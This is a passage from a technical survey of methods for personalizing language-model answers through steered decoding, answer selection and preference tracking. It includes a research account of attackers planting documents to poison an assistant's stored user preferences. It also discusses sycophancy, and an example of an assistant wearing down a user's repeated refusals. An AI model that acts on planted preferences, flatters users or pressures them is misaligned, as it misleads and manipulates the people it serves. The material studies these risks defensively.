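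Drift chooses each token by *top-p* sampling with $p=0.9$, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, discards the rest, and samples from those kept. Kim and colleagues recommend a filter of this kind because steering makes the next token less predictable, and the extra variety can include unreliable tokens. On average, the next token's entropy rose from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. For a choice between two tokens, that would be a change from about a 95/5 split to about 84/16.

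PAD and Drift also filter tokens at different points. PAD discards improbable tokens before it adds any reward, so only the frozen model's probabilities determine which candidates are eligible. Drift filters after steering, so the small model can bring in a token that had a very low probability under the frozen model. Drift can therefore change the wording more, but it is less protected against odd tokens when a cue raises their probability under the small model.

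### Setting the guidance strength

The preference weights determine how the system trades one quality against another, and the guidance strength determines how much of the frozen model's own judgment it gives up in return. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), changing only $g$ has this effect on the first word:

| Guidance strength | Chance of "Certainly" against "Sure" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
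| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 4 | 94% |

A system that always takes the highest score would switch from "Sure" to "Certainly" at a strength of about 0.79.

Scaling up all the weights would have the same effect as raising $g$, but keeping the two separate is still useful because the right strength depends partly on things the user's choices don't reveal, such as the scale and reliability of the token rewards. An operator can tune $g$ once on a set of test prompts and then change only the weights for each user.

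The strength needs careful tuning because small effects add up over a long answer. If one style gets an extra 0.05 per token after multiplying by $g$, a 100-token answer in that style gains 5 in total. Adding 5 to a whole answer's log-probability before renormalizing would multiply its odds by $e^5$, or about 150.

Chen and colleagues tested PAD with different strengths on the P-Soups prompts. As the strength increased, the reward scores rose at first, but the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness eventually fell. They attribute this drop to strong steering taking the answers too far from what the frozen model knows. The answers' vocabulary became slightly more varied with strength, so variety wasn't a sign that the answers were still good.

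They chose a strength of 1 because it gave the highest average reward on their validation data. However, a large gain in humour could raise that average even if helpfulness declined. It would be safer to track a quality that no user is steering, such as factual accuracy, and stop increasing the strength before that quality drops.

A larger $\beta$ strengthens steering in PAD's decoding rule, where it multiplies the reward, but weakens steering in Drift, where it divides the reward. This makes it easy to adjust the strength in the wrong direction. PAD's strength of 1 and Drift's strength of 2 also can't be compared directly, because their rewards have different scales.

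### Steering from a stated preference, without weights

Two related methods use the same kind of arithmetic but don't estimate any weights. The user writes a preference, such as "Be formal", and the frozen model computes its next-token probabilities twice, with and without that sentence in the prompt. The system then exaggerates the difference, so the tokens that the sentence made more likely become more likely still.

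*Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge et al., 2024) does this in a single step by moving the logits along the direction of the difference. The method needs no training or annotated comparisons.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, repeat the adjustment many times for each token. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the probabilities without the preference and $\pi_1$ the probabilities with it. Each iteration computes

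$$\log\pi_{t+1}=\frac{\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}u_i+\lambda\eta t\log\pi_1+\log\pi_t}{t\lambda\eta+1}+\text{constant},\qquad u_i=\alpha\,(\log\pi_i-\log\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the method exaggerates the difference, $\lambda$ holds the result close to $\pi_1$, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The formula solves each optimization step exactly, so the iterations add very little computation.

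Every term is a multiple of $\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ or $\log\pi_1$, apart from constants. However many iterations it runs, the result therefore has the form

$$\log\pi_{\text{base}}+c\,(\log\pi_1-\log\pi_{\text{base}})+\text{constant}.$$

Ordinary prompting corresponds to $c=1$. With the published settings ($\alpha=\lambda=2$ and $\eta=10$), $c$ is about 4.5 after 20 iterations, 5.6 after 60 and 6.1 after 100. Suppose adding "Be formal" to the prompt changes the probability of "Sure" from 60% to 50% and that of "Certainly" from 30% to 40%. If the next word is one of these two, prompting raises the chance of "Certainly" from 33% to 44%, and 60 iterations of Amulet raise it to 88%.

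So the number of iterations is another setting for guidance strength. This fits the results: most runs scored best with 40 to 80 iterations and scored worse with more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later iterations overfit the contrast between the two prompts, which only approximates what the user wants.

Amulet had the highest reward-model score in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference, and Linear Alignment in 20%. The gains depended heavily on the model. For "creative" answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.34 with the preference in the prompt, 0.43 with Linear Alignment and 0.56 with Amulet. For "verbose" answers from Qwen2-7B, Amulet scored 0.30 and prompting scored 0.32. Both methods exaggerate the same difference, so Amulet's advantage may come largely from exaggerating it more. Running Linear Alignment at several strengths would be a good way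 to check this.

Neither method can learn from a user's choices. But if a developer gave the frozen model several cues and weighted each difference separately, the result would be Drift with the frozen model as its own scorer.

### What steering costs and what access it needs

On one graphics processor, the frozen model took 120 seconds to generate PAD's test answers without steering. With PAD, it took 256 seconds when the system always picked the highest-scoring candidate and 358 seconds when it sampled. Memory use rose from about 17 GB to 34 GB. The extra 17 GB is roughly what a second eight-billion-parameter model would need at two bytes per parameter. One pass of PAD's backbone covers all ten candidates because it gives log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

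With seven attributes and the base prompt, Drift runs eight passes of its one-billion-parameter scorer for every pass of an eight-billion-parameter frozen model. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, Drift roughly doubles the computation per token. The small passes are independent and can run in parallel, so the time per token may increase less than the computation does. Amulet and Linear Alignment need two passes of the frozen model per token.

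Access to the frozen model is often a harder limit than compute. Token-by-token steering requires the model's logits or log-probabilities at every step, as well as control over which token comes next.

| Method | What it needs from the frozen model | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | Log-probabilities of the top candidates | The system must convert candidates if the backbone uses different tokens |
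| Drift | Logits at every step | The small model must use the same tokens |
| Linear Alignment and Amulet | Logits under two prompts | One model does everything, so there is no mismatch |
| Best-of-N with a separate scorer | Finished answers only | The scorer can use any tokens |

Adding two models' logits position by position is meaningful only if the models share a vocabulary. Otherwise, token 5,012 might be "formal" in one model and part of "photosynthesis" in the other. Kim and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of Drift, since it can only be used with a frozen model that has a small related model with the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

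Many operators reach a model through a closed interface that returns only text, which rules out all the token-by-token methods. They can still request several answers and rank them with the user's weights. Drift's small model could score these answers even if the frozen model uses different tokens, because it can divide a finished answer into its own tokens. Operators can also write the inferred preferences into the prompt, as EXACT does with its attributes. If the interface returned log-probabilities for a few candidates and accepted a partly written answer, they could also apply PAD's rule, but they would have to send a new request for every token.

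### Choosing among finished answers instead

Best-of-N is easier to run, and its reward model scores complete answers, so it doesn't have to predict how an unfinished one will end. The main weakness of best-of-N is that it can only choose from answers the frozen model writes. If 1% of the model's answers are funny, ten samples will include a funny one about 10% of the time, and 64 samples about 47% of the time.

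Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using PAD's reward model for both. Separate reward models then scored the answers.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.92 | 120 s |
| PAD, token by token | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 256 s |
| PAD, best of ten | 1.21 | 1.09 | −0.78 | 1,250 s |

Best-of-N did slightly better than token-by-token steering on harmlessness but barely improved humour, probably because the frozen model's ten answers rarely contained a joke. Token-by-token steering made the answers much funnier and took about a fifth as long.

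Drift also did better than best-of-N. After learning from 100 examples per simulated persona, Drift produced answers that beat the frozen model's 61% to 63% of the time, while best-of-ten won 52% to 54%. This comparison is weak evidence about decoding, though, because best-of-N used a conventional reward model trained on the same 100 examples, and such models predicted the personas' choices poorly. To isolate the effect of decoding, Kim and colleagues would have to rank the ten answers with Drift's own weights.

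#### How much there is to gain from selection

Ma, Zhang and Zhao argue for selection in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026). They ran a frozen seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on nine datasets, with tasks that included writing headlines, rephrasing tweets, answering personal questions and explaining recommendations. Each prompt contained some of the user's history or a summary of it. They measured how closely each answer matched a reference text for that user, often one the user had written, with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

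In an *oracle* experiment, they generated 64 answers and picked the one closest to the reference. The oracle's score kept rising as the number of answers grew, with no sign of levelling off at 64. Four existing reward models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, then chose from the same answers. The best of them achieved at most 23% of the oracle's improvement over a single answer, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On the personal questions, it did no better than picking an answer at random.

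Ma and colleagues conclude that the frozen model can already write well-personalized answers and that the hard part is finding them. But the oracle's scores probably exaggerate how much a user would gain. The highest of 64 scores will tend to exceed the average even if the answers differ only in which words happen to match the reference. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, picked the same best answer as ROUGE-L in only 12% to 37% of cases. Much of the oracle's advantage may therefore be luck on one measure, which no selector could reproduce without seeing the reference.

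#### A small ranker that reads hidden states

To capture more of this gain, Ma and colleagues trained a small network to rank the model's answers by predicting which would have a higher ROUGE-L score. The network uses the frozen model's *hidden states*, the numbers that the model computes as it reads text. It takes three vectors of 3,584 numbers each, for the question, the user's history and the answer, and produces a single score. The default version has 2.8 million parameters.

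It chose better than all four reward models on every dataset. With the hidden states available, scoring 64 answers took 0.098 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds on average for the large reward models. The current implementation recomputes the hidden states in a separate pass, which reduces the speedup to about 18 times. Generating the answers still takes most of the time.

The ranker fits no weights for individual users. Its only information about a person is the history in the input, and it may not use that history much. On the recommendation datasets, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 when Ma and colleagues gave the ranker another user's history. The same was true when they swapped the fitted parameters of methods such as PReF and LoRe. They explain that the candidates were already personalized, since the frozen model had the user's profile in its prompt. The ranker seems to have learned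 what a good match usually looks like in each dataset, so its success isn't evidence that it can recognize one person's taste.

#### Guidance only where the model is uncertain

The same ranker can also steer the choice of tokens. At each step, the system measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, this time with natural logarithms. If the entropy is 1 or less, it keeps the frozen model's first choice. Otherwise, it computes which change in the hidden state would raise the ranker's score most. It multiplies this direction by the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, which gives an adjustment $v$ for every token in the vocabulary:

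$$h'=h_{\text{LLM}}+5\,\min\!\left(\frac{H-1}{7},\,1\right)v.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.6, "Certainly" has 0.3 and a third word has 0.1, the entropy is about 0.9 and the system makes no adjustment. If the entropy is 2.4, it adds the adjustment at full size ($5\times0.2=1$). The guidance strength changes from token to token, and the system doesn't intervene when the frozen model gives one word nearly all the probability. With these settings, it intervened at 4% to 39% of steps, depending on the dataset.

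On seven of the nine datasets, guided decoding's single answer scored higher than one random answer but lower than the ranker's choice from four. On tweets it beat the ranker's choice from 64 (0.426 against 0.412), but on headlines it did worse than one random answer (0.136 against 0.144). Ma and colleagues therefore present guided decoding as a complement to best-of-N selection.

Even this partial gain may not come from the ranker. The guided answers used the highest-scoring token at every step, while best-of-N sampled its answers randomly, and that difference alone could change the scores. When Ma and colleagues raised the entropy threshold from 1 to 4, the system intervened much less often, yet ROUGE-L changed by less than 0.005 on every dataset. Cutting the adjustment to a fifth of its size made as little difference. There is no comparison with unguided answers that also use the most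 probable token at every step.

The result also doesn't show how well token guidance works in general, because Ma and colleagues trained their ranker only on finished answers and then used it to evaluate unfinished ones, while PAD's reward model learns a separate score for each token. PAD's large gain in humour suggests that guidance is most useful when the frozen model rarely produces what the user wants. When good answers are common among the model's samples, selection is probably better if the operator can generate enough samples.

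## Whether a user's preferences stay the same

Most of the methods so far fit one set of weights to a user and apply it to every later prompt. Suppose the immunologist's estimated weight on technical depth is 0.8 in March and 0.1 in June. The right response depends on why the estimate changed. She may have changed her mind, but the estimate could also have moved because it is based on only a few answers, because she chooses somewhat at random between answers she likes about equally, or because most of her questions in June were about a holiday.

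| Cause | What would reveal it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few answers | The estimate settles as the user answers more questions | Ask more, and steer gently until then |
| Noise in the choice | The user gives different answers to the same pair within days | Average over many choices |
| A different context | The preference reverses with the topic and comes back when the topic does | Keep separate weights for the contexts |
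| A real change of mind | Old pairs get new answers, and the new answers hold up when repeated | Discount the old choices |

A user's choices are not fully consistent, so even a system that knew their preference weights exactly would mispredict some choices. Collecting more answers from the user makes the estimated weights more precise but does not reduce this inconsistency.

Showing an old pair again is the most informative check, because the texts are identical both times. Suppose the immunologist picks the more technical answer in a pair 85% of the time. If she judges the pair twice in March, her answers agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. If her preference hasn't changed by June, a March answer and a June answer agree just as often. If she now picks the technical answer only 15% of the time, March and June answers agree about 26% of the time, while two June answers still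 agree about 75% of the time. Ordinary records rarely allow this comparison, and rules for choosing questions, such as PReF's, tend to avoid repeats because they favour questions about the least certain parts of the user's estimated preferences.

### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. Participants first compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model had written both answers in each pair, one with access to notes about the participant and one without. Participants could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

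| First judgment | Same answer preferred on repeat | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These figures limit how well any method can predict a single choice. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite in a pair with probability $p$, independently each time. Two choices agree if both are the favourite or both are the other answer:

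$$\text{agreement}=p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 73.9% gives $p\approx0.85$, and 58.6% gives $p\approx0.71$. A perfect predictor would always pick the favourite, so it would match about 85% of strong preferences and 71% of slight ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9.

The ceiling on accuracy is higher than the repeat rate because the repeat test compares two noisy choices, while a perfect predictor adds no noise of its own. By this calculation, the model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could gain another 12 points on its 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences. The paper describes that accuracy as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%, which suggests less room for improvement than there may be.

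The ceiling on a predictor's accuracy could also be lower, because $p$ probably differs from pair to pair. If participants were certain about 48% of the strong-preference pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still repeat their own choice 74% of the time, but a perfect predictor would also be right only 74% of the time. If repeated choices are independent, the ceiling for strong preferences must lie between 74% and 85%.

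The repeat rate, and therefore the ceiling, is too high if participants remembered their first choices, and too low if some of them changed their minds within three days. The test also seems to count "about the same" on the second occasion as a disagreement, which would make the repeat rate lower than if participants had to choose one of the two answers.

The sample is also tiny. Even if we treat the 46 strong judgments as independent, the 95% interval for their repeat rate runs from about 61% to 87%, which puts the upper limit on accuracy between 74% and 93%. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points. The pairs also all concern the use of personal information, and the answers were selected because that information changed them substantially. People may be more consistent about length, or less consistent when the two answers hardly differ.

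Still, it is unwise to judge a method against 100% accuracy, because the test's overall agreement of 68% implies that no method could exceed 80%. If choices in PRISM are about as noisy, VRF's 61.6% accuracy there is closer to the best achievable than it first appears, though still not much better than guessing.

### Opposite preferences in different contexts

A person's choices can be perfectly consistent even if they want opposite things from different answers. *EXACT* cites psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 work on constructed preferences, which holds that people form a preference when they need one rather than simply looking up a stored one, and that the task and its setting affect the result. If so, an estimated weight describes a person in a particular situation, such as comparing two answers side by side. A user may pick the longer answer in that comparison but find it tiresome when it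 arrives alone.

The paper gives several examples of one person choosing opposite styles. One annotator picked the longer summary of a post about a relationship, but the shorter summary of a post about a father's visit. Another preferred a clarifying question after asking for a poem about a white cat, but a direct answer on the subject of giving up meat. (The dataset labels seem to be the wrong way round, since the Reddit posts appear under PRISM.)

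Each example contains only one choice per prompt, so noise could explain it. In the repeat test, people shown the same two answers again failed to repeat their choice 32% of the time. Some of the examples may not be reversals. One user picked a lasagne recipe in numbered steps, but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying, which the paper presents as a switch from structured to narrative style. But the rejected lasagne answer, as excerpted, contains no recipe, only a remark that there are many great ones, so someone who always prefers prose might well have picked the recipe too. To show an effect of context, an experimenter would have to offer several choices between a short and a long answer on each topic, and return to the first topic after the second.

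#### When to keep separate weights

Suppose a user wants formality in work emails (a weight of +1) but dislikes it in messages to friends (−1). If half of the recorded choices come from each context, the fitted weight is 0, and the system doesn't adjust formality for either kind of message, which suits neither. Collecting more choices only reduces the uncertainty around the estimate of 0.

Keeping separate weights removes this error but leaves fewer answers for each context. When two answers differ by one unit of formality, a comparison carries at most a quarter of a unit of information about the weight, so the variance after $n$ answers is at least $4/n$ without a penalty. If two equally common contexts have weights that lie a distance $\delta$ above and below their average, the expected squared errors are roughly

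$$\text{one shared weight: }\;\delta^2+\frac{4}{n},\qquad\text{separate weights: }\;\frac{8}{n}.$$

Separate weights for two contexts work better than a shared weight once the number of answers, $n$, exceeds $4/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is half the difference between the two weights. If the weights are +1 and −1, this requires just over four answers. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, it requires more than 100, and until then the system does better by ignoring the difference. With 20 answers spread evenly over ten contexts, each context would have only two.

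As a compromise, the system can start with the user's general weights in each context and penalize departures from them, as it can with stated weights.

#### EXACT: one past choice as a guide

EXACT goes to the other extreme and treats every past prompt as a context of its own. It uses a list of 42 attributes modelled on Drift's. For each past comparison, it looks for a set $A$ of three attributes that, when added to the prompt, make the chosen response $y^+$ more probable relative to the rejected response $y^-$:

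$$\max_{|A|=3}\;\log\pi(y^+\mid x,A)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x,A).$$

The greedy search tries all 42 attributes, keeps the one that helps most, then adds the best second and third attributes one at a time. This takes 123 trials, while testing every possible set of three would take 11,480. In one check, the greedy sets reached 90% to 97% of the best possible value.

When the user sends a new prompt, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt by comparing embeddings and appends that prompt's three attributes to the new one, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The frozen model then writes the answer. The method needs no second language model and no access to logits during generation, and finding the attributes takes about 5% of the total time. But it has no preference weights, and it relies on one past choice. If that choice was a mistake, the system will repeat it whenever a similar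 prompt comes up.

The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted with three frozen models.

| Data | Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Past choices in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| PRISM | Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| PRISM | Reward model trained per user | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 |
| PRISM | EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
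| Reddit summaries | Past choices in the prompt | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Reddit summaries | Drift | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| Reddit summaries | Reward model trained per user | 54.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| Reddit summaries | EXACT | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

EXACT leads in five of the six comparisons. Gemini-3-Flash compared each method's new Reddit summaries with the plain frozen model's, and chose EXACT's 72% to 78% of the time and Drift's 66% to 69% of the time.

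The PRISM accuracies come from little data. Each of the three runs used about 20 pairs from each of ten users and kept a fifth for testing, which leaves about 40 test choices per run. With so few choices, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points across runs. The paper reports 0.1 to 1.0 points, which is hard to explain, especially since each run drew different users.

The best evidence that context matters comes from a test without retrieval, in which every prompt received the same three attributes and accuracy on the Reddit summaries fell by 6.5 to 8.8 points. However, the fixed set was the one that scored highest on the training data, and the method computes scores one pair at a time. If the fixed set therefore came from a single pair, the test compares attributes from a relevant past choice with attributes from an arbitrary one. A fairer test would use the three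 attributes that best explain all of a user's choices together.

EXACT also uses a theorem about prompt embeddings to explain why retrieval should beat pooling. The theorem shows that the average embedding of prompts from several topics lies far from the centre of any one topic, and that a system with enough examples can identify the right topic. It assumes, without proof, that a person's preferences follow those topics.

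#### Stable traits behind changing choices

Users can want quite different things from similarly worded prompts. Someone asking what a biopsy result means may want gentleness, while someone asking how biopsies work for an exam may want detail. One preference can also lead to different choices. A person who wants formal emails to strangers and casual ones to friends wants the tone to fit the relationship in both cases. If a reward dimension measured how well the tone fits the relationship, one positive weight would describe this person in both contexts.

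Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, look to personality for this kind of stability. They describe preferences with the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A language model answers multiple-choice questions about what a user would want, using only that user's preferences in other areas of life. On PrefEval, an existing set of synthetic preferences, the model answered 46% of questions correctly when given no preferences, 68% when given preferences from mixed traits and 83% when given preferences that shared the relevant trait. Adding two mismatched preferences to the matching ones lowered accuracy to 73%.

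The matching preferences were labeled, which they wouldn't be in a real history. On a new dataset that Zhao and colleagues built around the traits, ordinary retrieval by similarity reached only 30% without labels, where guessing gives 25%. A retriever trained to recognize personality reached 43%. This dataset's preferences are synthetic and generated from the traits, so the result can't show how much personality explains real people's tastes. But it shows that retrieval by topic similarity, which EXACT relies on, can miss the past choices that matter.

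#### Finding the relevant part of a history

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind Drift) tested whether language models can work out which context applies. It used 756 histories of simulated users, each with eight earlier conversations. In one, a researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen and computational methods when it is Dr. Park. The researcher never states this as a rule, so the model has to infer it from feedback on earlier drafts.

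Ten models from early 2025 or before had to infer the preference behind a new request. For the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49% of the requirements it inferred were correct (*precision*), and it found 65% of the true requirements (*recall*). When it saw only the conversations from the right context, precision rose to 70% and recall to 85%. Newer models may well do better, but the gap suggests that choosing the relevant history was much of the difficulty. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from applying a preference that belonged to another context.

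Most models did best on histories in which the user had changed their mind, although Kim and colleagues had expected these to be harder. This seems to be because models give more weight to recent conversations, and the current preference came last in those histories. A model can therefore appear to handle change when it is only relying on the most recent text. The same bias would lead to errors if the user had only switched topics for an afternoon.

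CUPID's users also state in every request the factor that determines which preference applies. Real users may not mention who will read an email, for example, and no retrieval method can match a context that isn't in the text.

People like answers less when a model uses a stored preference where it doesn't belong. When the model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had instructions to use personal notes sparingly, participants preferred the answer written with the notes 43% of the time and the answer without them 41% of the time. When it had instructions to use the notes wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

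### Recognizing a change of mind

Suppose a user who has always wanted detailed answers writes, "Just give me the short version." This could be a lasting change or a request for one answer. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, a method called CORE makes that decision explicit. It keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as "detailed" or "brief". After each message it either commits the new evidence to the profile, defers a decision because the evidence is unclear, or ignores it. If it commits, the update is

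$$b_t(v)\propto b_{t-1}(v)\exp\big(g_t\,\Delta_t(v)\big),$$

where $b$ is the probability of value $v$, $\Delta$ is the evidence for it in the latest message, and $g$ lies between 0 and 1. The formula has the same shape as the one that shifts a frozen model towards a reward, with the old profile in place of the frozen model.

For example, suppose the profile gives "detailed" 80% and "brief" 20%, and the message favours "brief" by 2. With $g=1$, "detailed" falls to 35%, so one message reverses the profile's ranking. With $g=0.25$, it falls to 71%, and if the system defers, it stays at 80%.

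Zhang and colleagues tested CORE on PERSIST, a benchmark of dialogues that first establish a user's preferences, then add ambiguous remarks and finally apply social pressure. CORE scored 80.8 for recalling the established preferences, against 71.9 for the best competing method. It wrote an unsupported change into the profile 11.6% of the time after preferences had been established, but 20.9% of the time when the pressure came first. CORE resists unsupported changes better when it already has reliable evidence of a user's preferences, so it is most likely to misjudge new users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may also be slow to update the profile when a user expresses a real change only weakly.

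#### Changes that the user never made

An assistant that reads documents and remembers what it learns may also store a "preference" that someone else wrote. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an agent that has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads a statement that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. The statement may also come from a file that an attacker planted.

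To tell a genuine change in preference from one planted by an attacker, a system could check how recently the user confirmed the old preference and whether the new claim came from the user or a document. Hossain and colleagues prove that these two clues aren't enough if an attacker can imitate them. Their bound depends on $D$, the total variation distance between the clues' distributions for genuine and planted changes, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The rate of accepting planted changes plus the rate of rejecting genuine ones is at least $1-D$. For example, if $D$ is 0.3 and the system rejects 20% of genuine changes, it must accept at least half of the planted ones.

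Their method, CAPTURE, therefore uses the whole history. It stores lasting, contextual and temporary preferences separately, and confidence in them halves after about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively, before any learned adjustments. The system can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit a belief to one context, revise it, hold a claim back until it is confirmed, or ask the user. A threshold limits questions to about one in twelve interactions.

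The table shows results on 480 simulated histories.

| Method | Follows genuine changes | Acts on planted changes | Stores jokes and weak hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the latest information | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Accept only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Standard network with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

The standard network also achieves most of the improvement over simple rules, so that improvement comes largely from training on labelled examples of real and false changes. Attackers who tailored their text to CAPTURE succeeded 24.7% of the time, about the same as the 22.1% for a rule that accepts only the user's own messages.

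When the context changed, CAPTURE also correctly limited a preference to one context in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a method that replaces old claims with new ones. Hossain and colleagues then replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. CAPTURE's lead in win rate over the replacement method shrank from 5.4 points to 4.5. But whenever CAPTURE asked a question in the replay, it received a correct answer from stored annotations, and real users may not always answer correctly.

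#### What this means for preference weights

CORE and CAPTURE work with statements, which often include clues, such as "from now on", about whether a preference will last. A click on one of two answers is harder to fake with text in a document, but it doesn't show whether the user has changed their mind. When a choice contradicts a well-established weight, the system could ask, "Is this just for this question?"

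Without such a question, the system's designers have to set how quickly old choices stop counting. In Drift's running sum, they never do. Someone who has picked the more concise answer 50 times, moving the sum by one unit each time, must pick the longer one 50 times before the sum returns to zero. Using only the last 20 choices would fix this, but then the weights could never become more precise than 20 answers allow, however long the user stays. A short window suits people whose tastes change, but it makes the weights needlessly unsteady for everyone else.

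### Choices that users might not endorse

A user may choose consistently but would reject those choices on reflection. For example, someone who asks for comments on an essay may always pick praise over an answer that points out a failed argument, then say after the essay is rejected that they had wanted to hear about the argument. If the comparisons were repeated, the user's choices would agree perfectly, and the fitted weight on praise would be large and positive.

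*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Fitting a model to people's choices can encourage it, as it did in PRISM-X. Stored information about a user can also encourage it. For example, if a system has a record that a user distrusts a medicine, it may slant its answer to a neutral question about side effects. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* names two benchmarks from 2026, OP-Bench and PersistBench, that test for sycophancy in assistants with memory.

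People don't always choose flattery or the most personal answer, though. In the same study, participants were less likely to prefer an answer that made unwarranted assumptions about them. Automatic judges, by contrast, strongly favored personalized answers. One reward model picked the answer with personal notes in 81% of comparisons, while the participants picked it in 45%. An operator who relies on such a judge could therefore add more personalization than users want.

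An operator who overrides users' choices needs evidence of what those users would endorse, and the most direct evidence is their opinion of the inferred preference. A system could ask the essay writer, "You seem to prefer encouraging feedback. Should I also point out serious problems?" It could ask again later, when the user knows how the advice turned out. The later opinion has its own bias, since people may blame good advice for results caused by bad luck, but comparing the two opinions would show which weights depend on the user's mood at the time.

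### How steering affects later choices

A system that acts on its estimate also changes the evidence it will receive. Suppose the immunologist's weight on conciseness is high, so all the answers she sees are short. Two candidate answers now differ by 0.1 units of conciseness instead of 1. The information in a comparison depends on the square of the difference, so each choice gives about a hundredth as much information about the weight. If her true weight has changed from 1 to −1, she picks the shorter answer 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%. The system would need well over a thousand comparisons to detect this change reliably, and until then its old estimate would seem to fit well.

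The same problem arises with the school pupil in the vaccine example. At 12, the pupil wants four plain sentences. By 15, the pupil might welcome a more technical answer, but a system that offers only plain ones will never detect the change. The system can avoid this problem by occasionally showing an answer that goes against the estimated weights, much as T-POP does with its exploratory answers, and by recording how each pair was generated.

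Steering may also change what people want. Someone who reads only short answers for a year may come to find long ones tiring. The system would then be right to predict that they prefer short answers, but partly because it had shaped that preference. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a related loop in conversation. The assistant infers what a user needs and answers accordingly. That answer stays in the conversation and informs the next inference. Over time, the assistant's replies may depend less on the user's latest message and more on its own earlier interpretations.

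In Yao's example, a tired user keeps saying they don't want to finish a report. The assistant knows from earlier conversations that the user fears losing their job, so it treats each refusal as a reason to find an easier way to write the report. The user eventually gives in and is later grateful. The user's satisfaction therefore can't show whether the assistant understood them or wore them down.

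The framework is conceptual, and the example illustrates it. Yao supports it with a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even an ideally rational user could gradually adopt a false belief through such exchanges. That simulation concerns beliefs about facts, and the exchanges may affect a preference, such as a taste for short answers, quite differently.

The study of 40 real users can't settle the question either, because they all used the same neutral assistant, and Hossain and colleagues applied the adaptive methods to the users' histories afterwards. An experimenter would need to randomly assign people to a steered or an unsteered assistant, then show both groups the same new pairs several weeks later. If the steered group had moved further towards the style it had been given, the steering would have caused the difference. Showing the pairs again a month after the steering stopped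 would reveal whether the change lasted.

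## Testing with simulated and real users

Researchers can test inferred weights by hiding some of a person's recorded choices, fitting the weights to the rest, and counting how many of the hidden choices the weights predict. But a method that steers a language model produces new text, which the person's recorded choices don't cover. Only the user can say whether a new answer suits them, and the user is usually no longer available to ask.

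Drift's experiment on PRISM had this problem. One participant asked about the American Civil War and preferred an answer that acknowledged differences of opinion to one that stressed neutrality. Kim and colleagues steered Llama with this person's inferred weights, and the new answer began "A sensitive and complex topic indeed." They count this as a success, but the participant never saw the new answer. They consider it practically impossible to bring annotators back to judge new outputs and call for a benchmark that collects feedback from real users online. Without one, most studies use a substitute for the user.

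### Language models that play the user

Each of the 84 simulated users in PReF's Attributes data is defined by two traits, taken from different pairs of opposites, and together the users cover every such combination. The seven pairs concern length, politeness, formality, humour, engagement, enthusiasm and confidence. To create a user, Shenfeld and colleagues named the two traits in a sentence in GPT-4o's system prompt. GPT-4o then chose between two answers to each of 100 prompts. It had also written the answers, with instructions to display contrasting traits. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts, which reduces any bias towards the first or second answer.

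Drift's Perspective data has only ten users but describes them in more detail. One persona is a seasoned consultant in construction and engineering. GPT-4 Turbo scored three answers to each question from the persona's point of view, and the scores determined which answer counted as preferred. A GPT model given the persona's description and a reward model trained on all of that persona's recorded choices later judged the text Drift generated.

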